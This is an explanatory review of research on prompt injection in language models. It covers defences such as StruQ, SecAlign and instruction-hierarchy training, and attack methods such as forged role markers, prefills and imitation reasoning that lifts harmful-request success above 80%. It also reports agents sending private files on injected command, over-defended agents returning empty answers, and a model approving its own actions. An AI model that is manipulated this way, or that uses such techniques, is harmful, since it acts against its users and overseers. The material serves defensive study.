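OpenAI's Harmony format shows how much of this protection disappears when users run the model themselves. When people use gpt-oss through an API or a program such as Ollama, the software applies the format for them. For developers who write their own software, OpenAI publishes the full layout and a library that converts messages into tokens. The library takes each message as a separate item with its own role and channel, so developers don't have to type any markers.

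A Harmony prompt ends with a start marker and the word "assistant". The model then writes the rest of the header, including the channel, and normally begins with the reasoning channel. Someone who runs the weights can write the rest of the header instead, and so choose whether the model reasons before it answers. The prefill tests on gpt-oss-120b could skip the reasoning this way.

OpenAI also instructs developers to delete the model's reasoning once it has given a final answer, but to send the reasoning back with the tool's result if the model has called a tool. Claude's API encrypts this reasoning and ties it to the conversation. Harmony leaves it as plain text between two markers, so whoever runs the software can change it before the model reads it again.

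OpenAI could not fix this with encryption, because a model on a user's own computer has to receive the reasoning as readable tokens. Someone with the weights can also write the top-ranked system message.

A company that offers gpt-oss to its own customers can restore most of these limits, since customers reach the weights only through its server. The company can convert typed markers into ordinary text, refuse prefills, and keep the history and reasoning on the server. These protections come from the company's software, so two services that run identical weights can expose different parts of the format.

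## Training models to treat marked text as data

When an assistant opens a web page, software normally passes the page to the model labelled as tool output, and well-designed software also turns any markers typed on the page into ordinary text. The label helps only if the model treats the labelled text as data. The model reads the page in the same sequence as the user's request and may follow anything that looks like an instruction.

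A user asks an assistant to summarise a page about tomatoes, and one line on the page tells AI assistants to answer in French. If the summary comes back in French, the page's author has chosen its language, which was the user's choice to make. This prompt injection is harmless, but the same weakness in an assistant that reads and sends email could lead it to forward private messages to a stranger. Refusal training gives little protection, because forwarding an email is usually a reasonable thing to do.

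Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, compare the problem to a flaw in early payphones. The telephone network sent its control signals over the same channel as speech. One of these signals, a 2600 Hz tone, meant the caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, so people could use it to make free calls. Telephone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. *StruQ*, short for structured queries, tries to give language models a similar separation between instructions and data.

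### A front end and a new kind of training example

The first part of StruQ is a front end, a program between the application and the model. It receives the developer's instruction p and the data d separately and arranges them as

I ⊕ p ⊕ D ⊕ d ⊕ R

where I, D and R are headings for the instruction, the data and the response, built from reserved tokens. Before it does this, the front end deletes the text of every reserved token from d. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one marker could join the text on either side into another. It also removes a typed symbol that resembles part of the headings, because early tests showed that imitations with this symbol sometimes worked.

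The second part is fine-tuning, which starts from a base model and an ordinary set of instructions and answers. Half of the examples stay as they are. In a quarter, software takes the instruction p′ and data d′ from another example and adds them to the end of the data:

I ⊕ p ⊕ D ⊕ d ⊕ p′ ⊕ d′ ⊕ R

In the last quarter, it also puts a false reply and made-up headings before p′, so that the data looks like a finished exchange followed by a new one. Examples without a data field stay unchanged. The target is always the answer to p. The injected instructions are harmless requests from the same dataset, so nobody has to write attacks.

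Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 7B and Mistral 7B with 208 requests that included data. The injected instruction was to print a particular word, which made success easy to detect. Some attacks used fixed text written in advance. In others, a program optimised the injected text for each request. The two optimised attacks were Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which another language model rewrites the injection, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the target model's weights to search for an effective string of tokens.

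The strongest fixed attack worked 96% of the time on both undefended models. With StruQ, no fixed attack worked more than 2% of the time, even when it used close imitations of the headings that the filter had missed. The optimised attacks did much better. TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral, while GCG still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. TAP's 36% on Mistral is more worrying for a hosted service, because TAP needs only the model's answers while GCG needs access to the weights.

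The training examples may explain the gap. They pair each request with a random, unrelated instruction, whereas 68% of the injections that TAP generated against the defended models were closely related to the original request.

### Training on the wrong answer as well

StruQ trains the model only on correct answers. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this does little to reduce the probability of the answer the attacker wants. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᴸ possible answers of length L, so making one of them more likely has little effect on the probability of any other.

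SecAlign therefore uses preference training, a method that developers normally use to teach models which of two answers people prefer. Each example has an input x with an injection in its data, a good answer y₊ to the real instruction and a bad answer y₋ to the injected one. Both answers come from the original dataset, so this needs no human labelling either. The loss is

L = −log σ(β log [P(y₊ | x) / P₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [P(y₋ | x) / P₀(y₋ | x)])

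P is the model in training, P₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start P equals P₀, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2. The loss falls as y₊ gains probability relative to y₋. The comparison with P₀ discourages unnecessary changes to the model.

In experiments on Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the bad answer to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without affecting the good answer. The table compares the two methods with a later version, Meta-SecAlign, on the same 208 requests, with attack success rates (ASRs) before and after training. Utility is the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to those of a reference model.

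| Defence and model | Fixed attacks, ASR (%) | Optimised attacks, ASR (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama 7B | 96 → 1 | 97 → 58 | 67.2 → 67.6 |
| StruQ, Mistral 7B | 96 → 2 | 99 → 56 | 80.0 → 78.7 |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B Instruct | over 50 → 0 | 89 → 1 | over 70, no drop |
| SecAlign, Llama 3 8B Instruct | over 50 → 0 | 97 → 8 | over 70, no drop |
| Meta-SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 95.7 → 0.5 | 98.1 → 47.1 | 44.2 → 44.7 |

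The optimised attack is GCG in the StruQ and Meta-SecAlign rows, and the best of three optimised attacks in the SecAlign rows. Meta-SecAlign's utility looks low because it was compared with a much stronger reference model. The choice of models does not fully explain SecAlign's advantage over StruQ. The SecAlign experiments also applied StruQ to the same two chat models, and optimised attacks then had an ASR of 27% on Mistral and 45% on Llama.

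### A shortcut that disabled agents

SecAlign's good utility score was measured on ordinary requests, but prompt injection matters most for agents, which are assistants that use tools and act on the results. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained larger models with SecAlign and found that it badly damaged their ability to work as agents. Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of tool use, before the training and 6.2% after it. Its score on WASP, a web-navigation test, fell from 62.2% to 45.9%.

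The cause was the position of the injections. SecAlign had always put them at the end of the data, so the model could learn to ignore the last instruction in the last message, whoever had written it. In AgentDojo, the system message already contains several instructions, and the user's request comes after them. When one user asked the assistant to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, a model with this shortcut returned an empty answer. SecAlign's ASR on AgentDojo was 0%, but an agent that does almost nothing would also have a low ASR.

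Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half of the injections at the start of the data, and it has the model itself generate both the good and the bad answers before training, instead of taking them from an old dataset. With the model's own answers, varying the position raised the AgentDojo score from 15.5% to 84.5%. With the old dataset's answers, the score stayed at 15.5% even with varied positions, so both changes were necessary. Answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, gave less protection than the model's own, with attack success rates of 36.2% and 4.0% respectively on one test. This may be because the training also had to teach the model GPT-5's style.

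The defended model's score of 84.5% is well above the undefended model's 59.8%, an unusual result for a defence. In the logs, the undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept restarting the same one. The defended model mostly avoided these failures, but it is unclear why. Three other models each lost one or two points on the same test when defended, which is probably closer to the defence's usual effect.

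A good defence should also leave a model able to work with text that contains instructions. If the user asks for a translation of the tomato page, the line about French is part of the text to translate. When Chen and colleagues asked the 70B model to rewrite commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time after Meta-SecAlign, compared with 19.8% before.

Optimised attacks succeeded much more often than in the original SecAlign experiments. GCG succeeded 28.8% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign and 20.7% with Meta-SecAlign. Against the 70B model, the rates were 53.8% and 47.1% respectively. The models and some details of the tests differ from the earlier study, so this is not a direct replication, but the results show that single-digit success rates do not hold in general.

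### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish two kinds of text, but a commercial assistant receives text from at least three sources: the company that runs it, the user, and third parties whose text arrives through tools. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking.

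Users need to be able to give instructions, so the model can't ignore everything below the top level. Wallace and colleagues distinguished lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones from those that don't. For the first kind, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For the second kind, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise continue. They treated every instruction on a web page or in other tool output as the second kind.

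This training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%. It also helped against kinds of attack that weren't in the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than web browsing. Explaining the ranking in a system message worked far less well than training. The main drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests on two tests of borderline cases, one of which used harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

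Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, another OpenAI paper, turn the order, which by then included the developer role as a fourth level, into a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the set of answers that the instructions at level i allow. Starting from the top level,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

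If the user asks for a summary in English, no answer can follow both the user's request and the instruction in the tomato page, so the model ignores the page's instruction. But if the user didn't mention a language, a French summary follows both, so under the formula the model should write one. A ranking therefore settles conflicts but does not by itself make the model treat tool output as data. The 2024 training avoided this problem by teaching the model to ignore all instructions in tool output, including any that the user would have wanted it to follow.

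*IH-Challenge* trains GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning. Each task has a simple high-ranked instruction, such as never revealing a certain number, and a lower-ranked message that an attacker model writes after testing several versions on the model being trained. A short program checks whether the answer followed the high-ranked instruction, so training doesn't need a judge model, which GPT-5 Mini could learn to fool. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing those counts as a failure.

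Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model resisted 100% of the attacks in OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections, up from 44%, but on a public test, CyberSecEval 2, the share rose only from 88% to 91%. In ordinary chat, the model's win rate against the older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%. Without the harmless look-alikes, the model was slightly more robust, but its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 61.3% instead of 77.3%.

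Other researchers have extended the approach. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on a five-level hierarchy and makes the loss depend on how serious a violation is. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates each preference pair from two text-processing instructions and runs a program for each instruction to produce the right and the wrong answer.

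### A source signal on every token

These methods all rely on markers at the boundaries between messages. A word in the middle of a long web page has the same token ID as that word in a system message. To identify the word's source, the model has to carry information forward from the last marker, so a convincing imitation of a marker can make it misidentify the source of everything that follows.

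*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) puts the source on each token instead. A model begins by looking up an embedding for each token xₘ, in this case the list of numbers that stands for the token inside the network. This design adds a second list that depends only on the source:

eₘ = E_token[xₘ] + E_source[hₘ]

Here hₘ is a number from 0 to 3 that identifies the source, and the model learns the values in E_source during fine-tuning.

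On the tomato page, every token would carry the signal for tool output, including those in the line about French. If the page contained a perfect copy of the user-message marker, the copy and everything after it on the page would still carry the tool signal. The application's software chooses hₘ, and the page's author controls only the tokens xₘ, so a forged boundary can no longer change the source label of the text after it.

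The signal marks where text came from, but the model still has to learn how to use that information. An optimised injection could make the model follow instructions in text that it correctly identifies as tool output. The design also can't correct an application that puts third-party text in the wrong field, and it requires changes to both the model and the software that supplies its input. There was no official code for segment embeddings when SecAlign appeared, so Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues could not compare the two. *ASIDE* (2025) also separates instructions from data in the model's architecture.

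### Attackers who know the defence

A fixed test shows how a model handles attacks that predate the defence. Real attackers can study the defence and change their approach after each failure. Researchers call a test adaptive if it allows this. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) targets StruQ and SecAlign with attacks designed around the models' architecture. The *Meta-SecAlign* paper lists gradient-based, search-based and trained attackers among those that can still defeat its model, and concludes that prompt injection "is not solved".

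In an adaptive test in *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to make the models break high-ranked instructions, offering bounties for success and letting them refine their attacks. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, despite making more attempts per task against the latter (an average of 52, compared with 33). The rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked each answer. The trained model had scored 100% on the fixed injections. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a perfect score on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that a model will resist attackers who adapt.

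OpenAI has since made adaptive attacks part of training. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to find injections that worked on its browser agent. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) scaled this up by training an attacker model against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. In each round, the attacker may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It earns a reward if the defender follows the injection, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. A defender therefore gains little by refusing to do anything, which discourages the kind of failure seen in the agents that SecAlign had disabled.

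GPT-Red found working attacks against all earlier GPT-5 models, and it succeeded more often than the human participants on scenarios from a public injection contest. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as an earlier model on its hardest test of direct injections, which come from the user and target the system or developer message. According to The Hacker News (2026), the earlier model was GPT-5.5, released four months before. This is a large improvement, but on one internal test, and *GPT-Red* still describes robustness as "far from solved".

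OpenAI's safety reports on newer models show mixed results on jailbreaks, a related problem in which the user is the attacker. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to them than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI reports that jailbreak resistance had got worse in some respects, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and that the company adjusted the models' refusals in response.

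### When authority makes forgery more useful

Training a model to respect role markers also gives attackers a reason to imitate them. *ChatInject* (2025) tested this on agents by placing imitated markers in tool output. Injections written as multi-turn conversations succeeded 13.8% of the time on average without the markers and 45.6% with them. The markers had little effect on Grok-2, whose template has only a light separator between messages. This fits the idea that imitated markers work because the model has learned to treat its own markers as a sign of authority.

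*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model can learn this ranking even without special training, since its data contains many conversations in which the assistant follows the system message. The better a model has learned the ranking, the more an attacker may gain by successfully forging the markers. This is a reason to protect the markers rather than give up the ranking. Some evidence suggests that training can also help models resist imitation markers. StruQ trained its models on data containing false headings, and attacks using close imitations of the real headings then succeeded at most 1% of the time.

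An attacker may not need to imitate a marker. In one example from *GPT-Red*, the attacker model wrote a search result that resembled the target's own reasoning. Although the text arrived in an ordinary tool result, the target referred to it as reasoning it had already done and carried out the injected command on simulated user data.

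## Whether models recognise a speaker by label or by style

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ye and colleagues propose a general explanation for injections that succeed without copied markers, as in the GPT-Red example. They argue that models identify the source of a text mainly by its style, and only weakly by its role label (the markers around it). A web page written like a user's message would then receive some of the trust the model gives to users. They call this role confusion.

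If models recognise a speaker by style rather than by label, training them on an instruction hierarchy has a limited effect, because a model can rank messages by source only if it identifies the source correctly.

### Separating labels from style

In real conversations, each label usually comes with its own style. Text labelled as the user's is usually a question or a request, while text labelled as reasoning usually reads like working notes. A classifier trained to identify the role from a model's internal states during these conversations could succeed by detecting either the label or the style, so its accuracy would not show which one the model uses.

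Ye and colleagues avoided this confound by using text that belongs to no role. They took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five copies of each passage, labelled as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The copies have identical words, so any consistent difference in the model's internal states must come from the label.

They then trained a linear classifier at each layer, called a role probe, to predict the label from the internal state h of a single token:

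P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

Here wᵣ and bᵣ are numbers the probe learns for role r, and s runs over all the roles. P(reasoning | h) is the token's reasoning score, P(user | h) is its user score, and so on. The probe never reads the tokens of the label itself, so it has to detect the label's effect on the text inside.

Answers normally come after reasoning in the sequence, so a probe could learn position instead of the label. To control for this, Ye and colleagues put random filler of varying length in the reasoning before the answer, and matching filler at the start of the sequence for the other roles.

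### One conversation with three sets of labels

Ye and colleagues first ran the probe on a short conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. They tested it with the correct labels, with no labels, and with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The table gives the average score, in per cent, for the role that matches each text's style.

| Style of the text | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
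|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| User | 74 | 75 | 82 |
| Assistant | 96 | 92 | 92 |

With the correct labels, the user's text scored 3% as reasoning and the assistant's 5%, so the probe works on conversations even though it was trained only on web text. Removing the labels barely changed the scores, although it should have left the probe with nothing to detect. When everything had the user label, the reasoning-style text still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user.

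Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style has more influence than the label when the two conflict. This agrees with the earlier tests, in which Llama 3 kept refusing after typed labels replaced its control tokens. In both cases, the model seems to infer roles from ordinary text.

### The same test on four models

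In a larger test, Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations and had each of four open-weight models write replies. They labelled the entire conversation as tool output, the role in which an injection on a web page would arrive. The table shows the probe's scores for the user-style text, in per cent.

| Model | User score, user label | Tool score, user label | User score, tool label | Tool score, tool label |
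|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 3.8 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 5.3 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 4.1 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Under the tool label, the user score stayed between 76% and 88%. If the label alone determined the scores, the user score would have dropped to about 0% and the tool score would have risen to about 100%. Assistant-style text was even less affected and still scored 85% to 98% as assistant. The pattern was similar throughout the models' layers, so the label did not outweigh style in later layers either.

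But the label did have an effect, which tends to be hard to see in percentages close to 100. In gpt-oss-20b, the ratio of the user score to the tool score was more than 1,000 to 1 under the user label and about 9 to 1 under the tool label. In the other three models, it was between 17 and 23 to 1 under the user label and between 4 and 8 to 1 under the tool label. These ratios are rough because they come from averages over many tokens, but they suggest that the label weakens the signal from style without reversing it.

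This larger test covers user and assistant text but not reasoning. In a longer write-up updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues explain that the probe only works for roles that a model separates linearly. Every model they tried clearly separated user from assistant text, but fewer separated reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b separated all the roles especially well. The 85% figure for mislabelled reasoning therefore comes from a model that suits the method unusually well.

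### Imitation reasoning

Role confusion predicts that a model should give more trust to text written in the style of its own reasoning, even inside a user message. Ye and colleagues tested this on 313 harmful requests with six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. The attack success rate was 0–4% for the plain requests and for standard jailbreaks. When the user's message included imitation reasoning, the rate rose to 17–52% for the GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three. A judge model counted an answer as a success only if it supplied the harmful information, not merely if it lacked a refusal phrase. Three models from other developers had rates of 74% to 92%.

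Two variations help explain why the attack worked. When the imitation reasoning gave absurd grounds for complying, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 60%, compared with 63% for plausible grounds, so the quality of the argument made almost no difference. When the argument stayed the same but the wording was neutral, the ASR fell from 61% to 10%. Altering only the sentence structure cut the ASR to 26%, and replacing a single two-word phrase cut it to 42%.

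The exact size of these partial effects is uncertain. The paper attributes them to gpt-oss-20b, but their starting rate of 61% matches the average for all six models, while gpt-oss-20b exceeded 80% in the main test. The large drop after full rewording is better supported, because it appeared in every model.

These results show that style matters a lot, but they are less direct evidence that the models mistook the text for their own reasoning. A useful comparison would put the same text in the real reasoning field. Struppek and colleagues put text in that field for gpt-oss-120b and made many attempts, but only 25% of requests had at least one success. Their texts and requests were different, so the rates are not comparable, but text in the real reasoning field evidently does not always get the model to comply.

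Ye and colleagues also tested agents that had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a private file to an outside server. Ordinary injections, written like a user's command, succeeded 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. Adding imitation reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model tested.

### Probe scores and successful attacks

If role confusion causes these failures, injections with higher scores for the imitated role should succeed more often. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b with the original and reworded versions of the 313 imitation texts, 626 in all. They sorted the texts by reasoning score before the model had generated anything. The attack success rate was 9% in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest-scoring group.

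The originals had an average reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, perhaps because an imitation exaggerates the features that mark the style. The reworded versions averaged 29%. Because of this gap, the relation between score and success is weaker evidence than it seems that the score itself matters. Suppose the score had no influence, and all originals shared one chance of success while all reworded texts shared a much lower one. Sorting by score would still put most reworded texts at the bottom and most originals at the top, so the success rate would rise with score in much the same way. It would be better evidence to compare score with success separately among the originals and among the reworded texts.

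The agent experiment gives stronger evidence on this point. Ye and colleagues kept one command fixed and varied only the text around it in 212 ways, some of which stated or implied where the command came from. They measured the user score of the command but not of the surrounding text. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The surrounding text named a user as the source in 24% of the variants and in all of the top 5% by user score.

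Naming a user could make an injection more persuasive for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for the stated source. Each 10-percentage-point rise in the user score was still associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success (e^0.601 ≈ 1.8). The score therefore reflects something about the model's response that the stated source does not capture.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted version of the probe on two newer models, using 2,000 injections per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. They reported the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen injection scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

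| Model | Successful injections | Failed injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.80 | 0.76 |

System scores were higher for injections that worked, as role confusion predicts. However, this was not a strict replication. The adapted probe used the system score instead of the user score, and the experiment did not test the tool label because the third-party text was part of the user's message. Gupta and Tembey had also replaced some failed injections with successful ones that claimed more authority. These replacements made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, and their claims of authority could raise the system score by themselves.

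Another method in the same comparison measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction. It did better on successful injections, with an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. Role confusion may therefore be only one of the internal changes that accompany a successful injection.

### Position and the system label

For system messages, position seems to matter more than the label. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed all the labels, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly labelled, at token 100. The probe scored the unlabelled text at the start close to 100% as system. The score fell as the sequence went on, and the real system message scored about 5% despite its label. The probe had been trained on copies of the same text in matching positions for each role, so training did not teach it to associate early text with the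 system role.

This may explain why system messages lose priority as they get longer, and why moving an instruction from the system message to the user message often has little effect. On 160 prompts where the two messages conflicted, the ratio of the system score to the user score predicted, with an AUROC of 0.74, which instruction the model would follow. Token count alone gave 0.59.

The system role could be a special case, though. gpt-oss-20b requires its standard system message at the start of every conversation, so its training data probably contained few system messages anywhere else, and position would have been a reliable cue. Ye and colleagues leave testing other models to future work, but the results would matter for services that let developers add system messages partway through a conversation, as Anthropic's API now does.

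### What a linear probe can show

Ye and colleagues write that the role boundary "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal states. Their probes support a weaker claim. As a simplification, write a token's state as

h ≈ c + u + v

where c comes from the content, u from the label and v from the style. For a role with probe weights w, the label adds w · u to the score (before the formula turns it into a probability), and the style adds w · v. The web passages have no role-specific style, so v is close to 0 throughout the probe's training, and the probe learns only to make w · u large for the right role. It has no reason to make w · v small. A high score for unlabelled reasoning therefore shows that w · v is large, but u and v may still differ, and u may still be present.

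The overlap between u and v is probably not an accident, because reasoning-style text activates the reasoning direction and user-style text activates the user direction. Label and style must share some part of the model's representation. But the model could also keep information about the label in another direction, which this probe doesn't need. Training a probe on text whose style and label vary independently would show whether the label can still be read.

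The probe might also be detecting the kind of text the model is about to predict, rather than who is speaking. A language model's states help it predict the next token, and reasoning usually follows both a reasoning label and a passage in reasoning style, so a prediction of reasoning could raise the reasoning score in both cases. The main evidence that the signal also affects trust is the link between scores and attack success, but that evidence comes from changing the text, which may alter other things in the model.

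The internal measurements are also limited to four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The behavioural tests include commercial models, but outsiders can't inspect those models' internal states, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism operates in them.

### Experiments that change only the label

Labels clearly affect some models when style gives no clue. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same neutral texts in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the internal states of 25 open-weight models. If D is the distance between two versions of a text, their measure is

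R = D(user, system) / ½ [D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)]

A low R means that the assistant version stands apart from the other two. R was consistently low in 13 models, including both gpt-oss models. When asked, seven of the 13 could also correctly identify a message in the assistant's field as their own, while none of the other 12 models could.

Li and colleagues then edited the signal in six of the models. They replaced an assistant message's internal values along eight directions at each layer with those of the same text in a user message. The models then claimed the message as their own at most 7% of the time. Editing the signal also changed how some models played a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written a message, although nobody asked the models who wrote it. The wording was identical in every case, so the difference in behaviour must come from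 the label and the formatting that goes with it.

Part of this signal can come from the empty reasoning block that Qwen3.8-27B's template adds to earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left the block out and the model answered without reasoning, its probability of claiming its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

These findings are compatible with role confusion, because Li and colleagues held style constant while Ye and colleagues made it conflict with the label. The label leaves a usable trace in gpt-oss-20b, even though style can override the label. Li and colleagues also found that user and system messages produced similar internal states, which fits the weak effect of the system label. They did not test the tool label, which matters most for injections from web pages.

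Labels can also change how a model treats mistakes. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong claim in their own earlier reasoning and asked them to check it. In other runs, the same claim also appeared in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory in the system message. With the most effective of these outside roles, the models openly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often, a statistically significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

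The outside versions also repeat the claim as a separate message, so the comparison changes more than the label. In a further test on one model, Chen and colleagues found that separating the claim without a role label produced part of the rise, and adding the label increased it further. The effect was weak in gpt-oss-20b, where the largest rise was 17 points and not significant, and in Qwen3-30B, where only one outside role produced a significant rise. Ye and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen3-30B model and found that style had more influence than the label in both, so models may differ in how much they rely on labels. But gpt-oss-20b already rejected 77% of the wrong claims when they appeared in its own reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

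*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested injections on two larger open-weight models. Injections written in a model's own reasoning style succeeded in up to 50% of runs, while those written in a user's style never succeeded. Reasoning markers raised the success rate about fivefold on one model. Style and labels can therefore both strongly affect the same model.

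### Perceiving a role or remembering an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons why an agent ignores a command on a web page. One is role perception, in which the model recognises that the command is in tool output and ignores it, however it is worded. The other is attack memorisation, in which the model recognises a type of command that it was trained to reject. Role perception would also protect against new attacks, but an attacker can get around memorisation with wording that the training did not cover.

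They conclude that current models rely on memorisation. This would explain why models that do almost perfectly on fixed tests fail against people who keep adapting their attacks. It also fits the probe results, since a model that represents a web page as user text cannot easily reject the page's commands because of where they came from.

The low success of ordinary injections in the agent test is harder to interpret. User-style text scored 76–88% as user even under the tool label, yet most models followed such injections no more than 2% of the time. A high user score is therefore not enough to make a model follow an injection. The label's remaining influence or memorised patterns could have stopped the injections. The user's request also warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, which may have lowered the success rate by itself.

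A model could also ignore a command for reasons other than role perception or memorisation. The command might have nothing to do with the model's task, such as summarising a page, or obeying it might harm the user, for example by sending out a private file. Both reasons can apply to an attack the model has never seen. OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training improved resistance to kinds of attack that were not in the training data, which memorised patterns alone can't easily explain.

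A cleaner test would use a harmless, unfamiliar command and change only its label. The line asking for an answer in French would work well because nothing about it looks like an attack. If a model follows the line in a user message but ignores it in tool output, with the same wording and position, the label must be causing the difference. The position has to stay fixed to rule out the positional shortcut that SecAlign's models learned.

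Ye and colleagues also argue that memorisation undermines a model's own reasoning. A model that learns to discount text resembling reasoning, without identifying its source, must also discount the reasoning it produces itself. That reasoning then becomes less useful to the model and a less reliable guide to what it will do. In the June write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the leading commercial models now mostly resist imitation reasoning, apparently by detecting that its style differs from their own. A model that does this still relies on style, though more carefully. The write-up gives no measurements to support this explanation, so it remains an impression.

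Role confusion may also occur without an attacker. According to the write-up, Claude sometimes writes text in its own turn that sounds like a user's instruction and later treats it as one. This could be dangerous in an agent that needs the user's permission to act, because the model could in effect approve its own actions. The evidence consists of individual reports, so it is unclear how often this happens.

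The work of Ye and colleagues shows that several existing models are bad at distinguishing their own privileged text from untrusted input. In a blog post on 22 June 2026, Willison took it as confirmation that models cannot make this distinction, but the evidence does not show that better training or a different architecture would fail too. The security expert Bruce Schneier also recommended the paper in his post *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*. A reader commented there with a proposal to mark every token of internal text, which resembles the source signal in segment embeddings.

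Another reader of Schneier's post objected that better role perception would not end prompt injection, because people fall for fraud too. People usually know a message comes from a stranger, and some still do what it asks. Similarly, a model could correctly identify a web page as outside data and ignore every command on it, but still accept a false price or a made-up safety warning as fact.
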